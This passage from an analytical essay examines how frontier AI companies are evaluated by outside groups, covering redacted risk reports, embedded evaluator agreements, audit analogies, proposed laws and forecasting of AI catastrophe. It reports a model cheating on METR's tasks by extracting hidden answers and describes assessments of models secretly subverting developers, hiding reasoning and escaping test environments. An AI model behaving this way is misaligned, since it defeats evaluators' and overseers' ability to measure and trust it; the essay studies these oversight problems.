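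Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, gave more detail in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right trade-off.

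His argument has some force. If a few methods explain most of the acceleration, publishing them could start the race the assessment was meant to warn of. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, in the month it planned to sell shares to the public, and readers can't tell which reason led to any particular deletion. People had the same difficulty with the AEC's reticence about fallout in 1954.

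Brinsa objects that the public got the verdict without the evidence. thezvi also wanted fewer redactions, but thought the report was worth having even with them. He also supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would answer McCandlish better than a demand to publish everything, because his argument is about competitors, which is no reason to withhold the evidence from a small group of qualified people bound to secrecy. The government had shown warhead secrets to such groups for decades.

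McCandlish also promised that "in the coming weeks" Anthropic would publish new safety and security measures and its own analysis of the pace of progress, including where the company stood against its policy. The analysis could settle which baseline Anthropic applies to its threshold. But it would be another self-assessment, and the company would again decide how much of the underlying evidence to show.

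### Promises of employee-like access

On 12 September, while METR was still at work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and committed his company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. McCandlish has described the eleven-week assessment as separate from this commitment because it had begun earlier.

Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Accenture was already Anthropic's business partner, and other evaluators thought an embedded evaluator should not be one. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys models. METR got employee-like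 access at Anthropic on 15 October, two weeks before its assessment of the speed-up ended.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company would notice.
- METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest training run that uses rewards.
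- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its finished models behave as intended.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish them.

Apollo has published the most detailed terms. Six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months and assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim supports the two before it, because a clean record in tests and internal use is much weaker evidence if a model can hide its reasoning. Apollo therefore won't be able to treat the four claims as separate layers of protection.

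OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. These terms are better than those of the July pilot, in which the evaluators couldn't independently disclose redactions.

The rules for talking to staff are stricter. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI has approved certain employees in advance to speak with the evaluators. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators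 have to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the station that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss problems. She compared their position to that of an "employee" with no Slack who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. thezvi also concluded that the agreements fall short of what Altman had promised, though he praised the choice of evaluators and hoped the programme would become stronger. He noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the September White House accord, which called for independent assessments, and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge.

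OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that the company expected to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's outside assurance work, said the four groups had deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they are testing. Companies also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival, according to CNA. A rule that employees' statements must be confirmed can keep rumours out of a published report.

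Those are reasonable grounds for controlling what evaluators publish, but weaker grounds for requiring evaluators to tell the company who has approached them. Evaluators most need to hear from employees who think managers have misjudged a danger, and those employees have the most to lose if OpenAI learns of the conversation. Feynman asked NASA's engineers for their own estimates and learned how far the official one differed. Under Apollo's terms, an OpenAI engineer who isn't on the list could volunteer the same kind of information only after the company knew about the contact.

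## Who chooses, pays and admits the evaluator

OpenAI chose the four organisations that now assess it, agreed contracts with them and controls what they can see. Nobody has measured how much this kind of control changes what evaluators conclude about AI, but researchers have measured its effect in other industries where companies also tend to hire their own inspectors.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

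The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court ordered highly polluting plants to hire auditors, who visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could be barred from auditing. But each plant picked and paid its own auditor, often for less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors presumably weren't taking them.

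Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, nearly twice what other plants paid and enough to cover the work.
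- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, many of them just below it, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new rules cut false readings by 80 per cent, to about 6 per cent. Plants under the new rules then polluted an average of 0.21 standard deviations less. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28 per cent and reports that Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

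Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules. Better auditors therefore can't explain the result, which depended on who had hired the firms and whether anyone would check their work.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that each would be weak alone, because rechecks do little if plants can still reward a lenient auditor with more work, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the measurements. Certificates and a three-year limit weren't enough under the old system, and both appear in current proposals for AI.

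### Drug trials and the 737 MAX

Sponsors also affect published research that anyone can criticise. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64 per cent of the sponsored ones would. The cancer-drug study that Goldman cited gives a ratio of roughly 1.5 when expressed in the same way, which is somewhat higher than in the wider literature.

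The usual checks for bias didn't explain the gap. Sponsored studies were about as good at assigning patients randomly and following them up, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. But their written conclusions matched their results less often. Cochrane attributes the difference to biases that the standard checks miss. For example, a company can run an impeccable trial against a weak competing treatment. Part of the gap could also be a selection effect, as with the cancer-drug study.

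*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* suggests that it matters whether industry is a trial's only funder. Among 409 prominent trials with industry funding, the results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of those funded by industry alone and 80 per cent of those that also had other funders.

Boeing's 737 MAX is a more extreme case, because Boeing's own employees did part of the regulator's job. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers select staff who decide on its behalf whether a new system meets its requirements. This is attractive because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA, but they remain Boeing employees while they act for the government.

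The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, based on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) cited accident investigators' finding that Boeing had never fully assessed how a mistaken activation would look to pilots. It added that Boeing had told the FAA too little about the software's effects to prompt probing questions. The committee blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions, its management's lack of openness, and an FAA that had come to serve the company it was supposed to oversee. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so it was not a neutral verdict.

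Good Morning America quotes Peter DeFazio, chairman of the House Transportation Committee, as saying of the Boeing 737 MAX that "it was compliant and not safe". Boeing could satisfy every rule the FAA checked without anyone at the FAA understanding the danger. An engineer named Kucera told the Senate Commerce Committee about a similar conflict, having to test General Electric's engines for the FAA while also preparing them to pass those tests.

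### Remeasuring an AI model

Parts of the Gujarat method would transfer to AI quite easily. A second team could repeat a random fifth of an evaluator's tests on the same version of a model. If the choice is random each time, an evaluator who fudged ten results would have an 89 per cent chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A regulator could also plant a known flaw in a system and see whether the evaluator reports it, much as forensic laboratories slip test samples into an analyst's ordinary work.

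The college engineers could recheck a reading by returning to the same chimney and measuring the same gas, but nobody can recheck an estimate of the chance that a new model will cause an unprecedented disaster in this way. Suppose one evaluator puts that chance at 1 in 100 a year and another at 1 in 10,000. A year without disaster would barely help show which estimate was more accurate, so nobody would know who had earned a bonus for accuracy. An honesty scheme can therefore cover the measurements that go into a risk judgement, such as how often a monitor catches a misbehaving agent, but not the final step from those measurements to the conclusion that the risk is low.

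Gujarat had two further advantages over AI evaluation. Forty-two audit firms took part in the first year, enough to make random assignment meaningful, whereas only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model in depth. The regulator could also fine plants or cut off their electricity, which gave them a reason to care whether reports were accurate. Most published assessments of AI models carry no such penalties.

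The drug evidence probably applies more directly to AI evaluation than the pollution evidence does. An AI company that commissions an evaluation usually influences which question is tested, and a carefully run test would pass any check of its method even if the question was unlikely to produce a result the company disliked.

### Shares, old jobs and donations

Few people know enough to evaluate a frontier model, and many of those who do learned how at the companies they now assess. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI, for example. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point out that evaluators and company staff often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which AI risks matter. They worry that this produces a "monoculture" whose members scrutinise one another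 too gently.

Former employees may also still own shares. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that staff usually can't sell their stock until some time has passed, so someone who leaves a company for an evaluation group can still gain when the company does well. An evaluator may also hope for a job at the company later.

AI companies pay some evaluators under contract, as companies pay accountants. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations and relies on donations, although companies have given it computing credits and free use of their models. Refusing fees removes the incentive that corrupted the audits in Gujarat, where an auditor could lose a customer by writing a harsh report. But METR still needs access, and a company that dislikes its findings can decline to invite it back.

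*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that this dependence matters. It separates the power to design an evaluation from control of the resources the evaluation needs, such as computers, data, money and the model. In twelve African AI evaluation projects, evaluators who controlled only the design never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small and the projects had much less money than METR, but METR is in a similar position when it tests an unreleased model, because it designs the tests while the company owns the model.

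METR was unusually open about the terms of its review of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the text before publication. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it says the approval process changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat its review as "robust formal oversight".

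The results left much to interpretation. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated, for instance by extracting hidden answers, more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup.

| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure | About 11 hours (95 per cent interval 5 to 40) |
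| As missing data | About 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

METR published all three and said none was a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI supplied. A less scrupulous evaluator could have published only the first row, and a company with a right of approval could have pressed for that. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did, but readers have to rely mainly on METR's account to know this.

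METR defends the arrangement by arguing that companies need to be able to share technical details without having them published, and that evaluators learn how to do this work by doing it. Both points are fair, but neither requires letting companies block evaluators' conclusions, rather than just the technical details behind them.

### Should industry ties disqualify an evaluator?

Excluding everyone who has worked for an AI company would be a mistake. It would remove many of the people most likely to notice what a company has left out, just as a ban on former weapons scientists would have excluded Joseph Rotblat, who worked out the design of the Bravo bomb from its fallout. It would also leave a pool with a larger share of people who already thought AI dangerous. The Gujarat evidence also counts against exclusion, since the same auditors became much more truthful when their terms changed.

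A company can't take back a salary it paid an evaluator three years ago, but a bad report can lower the value of shares the evaluator still holds, and the company can refuse to hire an evaluator who embarrassed it. Rules about current shares and future jobs therefore make more sense than rules about past shares and jobs. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from a group of evaluation organisations, the AI Evaluator Forum, takes roughly this approach. According to Kalkar and colleagues' summary, it advises against people evaluating a company in which they or their immediate family directly own shares.

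Selling shares doesn't change how an evaluator thinks, and a shared assumption may be harder to spot than a shareholding. If every evaluator learned at the same few companies to look for the same few dangers, a team with no financial interest could still miss a danger that nobody at those companies had considered. Including evaluators from other fields would help. The designers of nuclear weapons, for example, needed atmospheric chemists to tell them about nuclear winter.

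### Government evaluators

A government can pay evaluators without asking the companies for money. Britain has gone furthest with its AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, which tests leading models before and after release. It has recruited senior people from the industry, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Few public bodies have comparable technical skill.

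The UK AI Security Institute could not verify the final safeguards of GPT-5.5 before OpenAI released the model. Safeguards can change until release, so an evaluator may test a version that customers never use. The institute had the expertise and no share in the profits, but OpenAI decided when to give it the finished system and when to release the model. British law doesn't require a company to wait for the institute's approval, or even to let it test a model.

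The European Union has more legal power. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and appoint independent experts to do so. This deals with the problem of admission, provided the Commission can find experts who know what to ask for.

Government evaluators have interests too. A government may want AI companies to invest in its country, or want their models for its armed forces. It can also play down a danger from its own programme, as the AEC did in its statements about fallout. Kalkar and her co-authors mention more practical difficulties, such as salary caps and funding that changes with the party in power. A government institute makes a good second opinion because its incentives differ from a company's, but it would be a poor sole judge because, like the AEC, it has interests of its own.

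### What the rules require

American lawmakers have begun writing rules for outside evaluators, which several bills call independent verification organisations. The table draws on Kalkar and colleagues for the American measures.

| Rule | Who may assess | Is an assessment compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, law since July 2026 | Auditors who are "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies | Yes, every year from 2028, for large frontier developers |
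| California SB 813, passed in September 2026 | Organisations that show a state agency their expertise, independence and documented methods | No |
| California AB 1405, passed in September 2026 | AI auditors, who must register with the state by 2029 | No, the duty falls on auditors |
| EU Code of Practice | "Adequately qualified independent external evaluators" | Yes for companies that sign, with exceptions |
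| FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress since July 2026 | Organisations with a licence through the Department of Commerce | It would be, every six months, for very large frontier developers |
| AEF-1 | Evaluators without direct shares in the company | No |

The rules cover who may evaluate in more detail than who pays. Illinois requires each developer to "retain" its auditor, so the company still chooses the firm and presumably pays it, which is awkward because the law also requires financial independence. The European Code likewise leaves companies to find their own evaluators. California does not require an assessment, so a developer that wants one arranges its own. Kalkar and her co-authors describe no central fund in any of the American measures, including the federal bill, and argue that new legislation would have to create one. AEF-1 covers evaluators' shareholdings but not the larger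 matter of who funds their organisations.

AEF-1 is the most specific about access. According to Adan and colleagues, it requires at least open-ended querying of the model and ideally access to its internal workings. Evaluators also need enough computing power to explore, enough time, and control over their methods and how they present the results. But AEF-1 is not binding. The European Code calls for "adequate" access and resources, which a company and its evaluator can easily interpret differently. For the American laws and bills, Kalkar's group lists standards that evaluators must meet, but no guaranteed level of access for those who meet them.

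Illinois has the strongest duty already in law, but its audit could repeat the problem DeFazio described at Boeing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the relevant section, which requires a company to publish its approach to managing catastrophic risk and then have an auditor check its compliance with that section. A company could write a weak policy, follow it exactly and pass. The audit would still help catch a company that ignores its own promises.

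The European Code lets a company go ahead without a qualified evaluator if it looked early and still couldn't find one, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty. The shortage of evaluators therefore weakens the requirement to use one, even if everyone acts in good faith.

### Three proposals

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want AI companies to undergo something like a financial audit, covering the whole organisation as well as its models. They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. They want the leading companies to reach the second soon, where auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but the methods for the top two levels don't exist yet.

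To keep auditors independent, the paper proposes standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction. An "auditor of auditors" could revoke a bad firm's accreditation. The paper also calls for urgent research into other ways to pay auditors. Many of its contributors work for organisations that could expect more work under such a system, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. That is a reason to scrutinise how much auditing they recommend, but it hardly explains their proposal for oversight of auditors.

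Charnock and colleagues think evaluators who work inside a company should be there continuously, have the same access to information as an employee doing similar work, and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. If the company refuses a request for information, it should give a reason. It could remove narrowly defined sensitive material from a report but not a finding it merely disliked, and the evaluators would say whether any deletion affected their conclusions. Serious concerns that the company didn't resolve would go to its board, and eventually to a government body if other checks failed. These terms would improve on those of METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

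Most of this still depends on the company's consent. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluation on a company's terms invites capture, in which an overseer gradually adopts the outlook and interests of the organisation it oversees. They compare the present market to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. They think evaluators inside AI companies also risk capture, even if they look formally independent, because developers influence the questions evaluators ask and what counts as good evidence.

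METR's public criticism of Anthropic's risk report is evidence against the strongest version of this charge. But a couple of frank reports in the first year, with the press and prosecutors watching, are weak evidence of how frank evaluators will be after ten years of renewed contracts. The credit rating agencies also had reputations to protect, and they still inflated the ratings of securities whose issuers paid them.

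Kalkar's group would make AI companies pay into a compulsory fund, and an independent administrator would then choose, assign and pay the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie had suggested a voluntary version in 2025, with each company contributing 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at the time. The compulsory version has better prospects because companies can stop contributing to a voluntary fund when it pays for a report they dislike. In Gujarat, the plants had no say over the money. The compulsory version also has the most direct experimental support of the proposals, although Gujarat combined the fund with rechecks and random assignment.

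A fund would not give an evaluator access to the company's material, so Kalkar and her co-authors also propose an arbitration body with the final say in disputes over access. If the company still withheld something, the evaluator could report that there was too little evidence to reach a conclusion, and this would count as a proper result. Otherwise a company could improve its assessment by hiding the worst material. The arbitrator would need to understand the technology well enough to distinguish real trade secrets from information that is merely embarrassing, and would probably have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as everyone else.

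## Forecasters who do not build AI

Evaluators without ties to AI companies are scarce. One alternative is to choose judges by how often they have been right about other things. Such track records are perhaps the best of Goldman's kinds of evidence. Some people have long records of forecasting elections, wars and prices, and most of them have nothing to gain from an AI company's success.

### How forecasters earn a record

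The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting competition held by an American intelligence research agency in the early 2010s. They recruited thousands of volunteers online and each year named the most accurate 2 per cent "superforecasters", as AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains. Most of the questions were about world politics.

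The competition used the Brier score. For each possible outcome, the scorer takes the probability the forecaster gave, subtracts 1 if the outcome happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. The score is the sum of these squares, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance that a government will fall by June. If it falls, the score is

(0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08

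If it survives, the score is 1.28. An answer of 50 per cent always scores 0.5. Forecasters get their best expected average by stating the probabilities they believe, so the score discourages both bluffing and excessive caution.

The Brier score, like any track record, is much less useful for rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 3 per cent chance and another gives it 0.4 per cent. If the event doesn't happen, they score 0.0018 and 0.00003, and both look excellent. If they give the same forecasts on ten independent questions and none of the events happens, the evidence favours the lower forecast by only 1.3 to 1. After a hundred such questions the ratio is 14 to 1, but nobody can run a hundred independent tests of whether a technology will end humanity.

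In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Tetlock and two colleagues conceded that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to questions about existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and there are no good short-term substitutes for the long-term outcomes. They proposed adding "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting what another panel of good forecasters will say. If the panels can't communicate, each panel's best guess about the other's forecast may be whatever the evidence supports. In a randomised experiment, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts about as accurate as those from ordinary scoring. However, it also rewards both panels when they make the same mistake.

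### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that Tetlock co-founded, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate change or threats to humanity in general.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others from their own group, then joined mixed teams of experts and superforecasters, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and also written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so each side had a reason to share its best arguments.

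The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4 per cent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median was 12 per cent among specialists and 2.1 per cent among superforecasters.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side had materially moved the other after four months of discussion. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when embarrassing feedback is a long way off. This could apply to both groups, since few participants will be forecasting in 2100.

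A selection effect may have raised the specialists' estimate, but even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.4 per cent is more than 1,000 times the limit of three in a million that Compton supposedly set for igniting the atmosphere. A government that applied Compton's limit to AI wouldn't need to know which group was right, because both estimates exceed it.

### Two months spent on one disagreement

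In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find out why. It published the findings in 2024 as *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The "concerned" group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. When the organisers asked instead about AI killing more than 60 per cent of people within five years, the median was 32 per cent in the concerned group and 1 per cent in the sceptical group.

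Neither group moved far towards the other. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about 1 percentage point. Even the sceptics, whom the organisers had mostly chosen for their forecasting records, were partly waiting for technical evaluators' findings.

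The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. These forecasts cover a broader set of harms than the earlier ones, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the disagreement seems to have been more about how soon AI could do great damage than about whether it ever could.

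### How the short-term forecasts turned out

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| What happened | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
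| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives a ratio of about 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour, but that is valid only if the results are independent, and all four depended on the rapid improvement of language models. If they amount to a single result, the ratio is closer to 2.5 to 1.

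The results on the climate questions are another reason for caution. Specialists expected the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Specialists also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, by more than superforecasters did. Experts may tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for green technology.

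The superforecasters and the experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other a continuation of current trends. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, though not enough to beat the trend rule.

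The institute also checked whether people who had done well on the short-term questions agreed about the long-term risks, and they did not. The correlations between short-term scores and long-term risk estimates were all close to zero, so the scores offer little help in choosing between 3 per cent and 0.4 per cent. The test covered bioweapons, energy and nuclear weapons as well as AI. A record on AI alone might be more informative, but four closely related surprises are too few to provide one.

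### What experts and forecasters say now

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which 339 experts from industry, universities and elsewhere make new forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel considered the chance of AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

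| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The figures for 2100 are close to the 2022 estimates for this kind of catastrophe, which were 2.1 per cent from superforecasters and 12 per cent from AI specialists. This fits the view that the two groups disagreed partly about how fast AI would progress, but it doesn't prove it, because the 2026 figures are experts' answers about imagined scenarios. If speed matters this much, the superforecasters' low estimates in 2022 are less reassuring, because superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the specialists did.

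The two groups now agree more on some questions. The median superforecaster gave a 70 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62 per cent for the median expert. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, also from 2026, the median expert who assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive this century expected it by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047. Both groups had also raised their view of AI's eventual importance since the panel began.

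*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports more alarming estimates from a survey of 272 AI experts, conducted between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. For 18 of the 24 kinds of risk they rated, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years was at least 10 per cent if nobody took further precautions. The highest average was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. It fell to about 12 per cent if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective measures.

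"Catastrophic" had a milder meaning in this survey than in the others. It covered more than a million deaths, but also more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The figures are also means, so a few very high estimates can raise them a lot. If nine experts say 2 per cent and one says 90, the mean is about 11 per cent and the median is 2.

These differences don't obviously explain the whole gap. LEAP's experts gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together, these imply a chance of about 16 per cent by 2031, which is lower than the Delphi figure for a single kind of risk with a much higher threshold for deaths. The Delphi study also counted harm to democracy and privacy, which may account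 for some of the difference. The choice of experts probably matters too. Saeri and colleagues point out that their participants specialise in AI risk, have no record as forecasters, and may have volunteered because they were worried. Each participant also rated only the risks they knew about, and people may be especially concerned about the dangers they study.

Small details of wording can also change what a survey measures. One LEAP question asked panellists to predict how the panel would later describe the pace of AI progress. The institute's first report treated the answers as the probabilities of slow or rapid progress, but someone who expects 20 per cent of the panel to call progress rapid may not think rapid progress has a 20 per cent chance. The institute corrected the report after readers objected, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

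### Do AI company employees give different answers?

The evidence on this is thin. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences, a far larger group than the tournament's. The median answer gave roughly a 5 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, but that headline figure combines researchers at companies and universities. The main results of MIT's Delphi study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also combine people from both. Its participants included professors, policymakers, staff of government safety institutes and risk managers at large companies.

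LEAP comes closer to allowing a comparison. Its *Wave 2* (2025) counts 57 industry professionals separately from 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy institutes. But its questions were about AI in science and medicine, and "industry" includes more than the few companies that build frontier models. The groups are also small, so if each were about evenly split on a question, a gap between the industry professionals and the computer scientists would have to exceed roughly 18 percentage points to be unlikely to arise by chance.

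A larger survey could show whether employees are more or less worried than academics, but not why. Their jobs might have changed their minds, they might know something academics don't, or the people who joined the companies might have had different views to begin with. Asking the same people before they join and again two years later would help separate these explanations.

### What a forecasting record can replace

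Superforecasters have two clear advantages over builders. Their probabilities have proved reliable, at least on ordinary questions, and they don't lose a career or a fortune if AI development slows down. In the tournament, they equalled the specialists over a wide range of subjects, including many in which they had no training, and nothing in the results suggests that they reason badly.

The skill that earned forecasters their track records may not carry over to an unprecedented event. A good forecaster often starts by asking how frequently similar things have happened. No new technology has killed a tenth of humanity, which suggests a very low probability that AI will. Someone who instead compares advanced AI to a more capable species arriving in a new habitat gets a much higher probability. A record of accurate election forecasts doesn't show which comparison is right.

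Forecasters also depend on builders for much of their information. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, halfway through the tournament, and released it the following March. People at OpenAI could therefore test a much stronger model than any available to the superforecasters, who were estimating how quickly such models would improve. The 2026 panel has the same problem, because its estimates depend heavily on the pace of progress, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative about that pace.

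Forecasters can't replace people with technical knowledge, but they could check some of what those people claim. An evaluator inside a company could turn its findings into questions that will be settled within a year, such as how many times agents will get out of a test environment, or what share of planted attacks a monitor will miss. The company's staff and superforecasters who had seen the same evidence would then forecast the answers. A few dozen questions would give both groups a forecasting record on AI itself and show whether employees are systematically too optimistic about their own safeguards.
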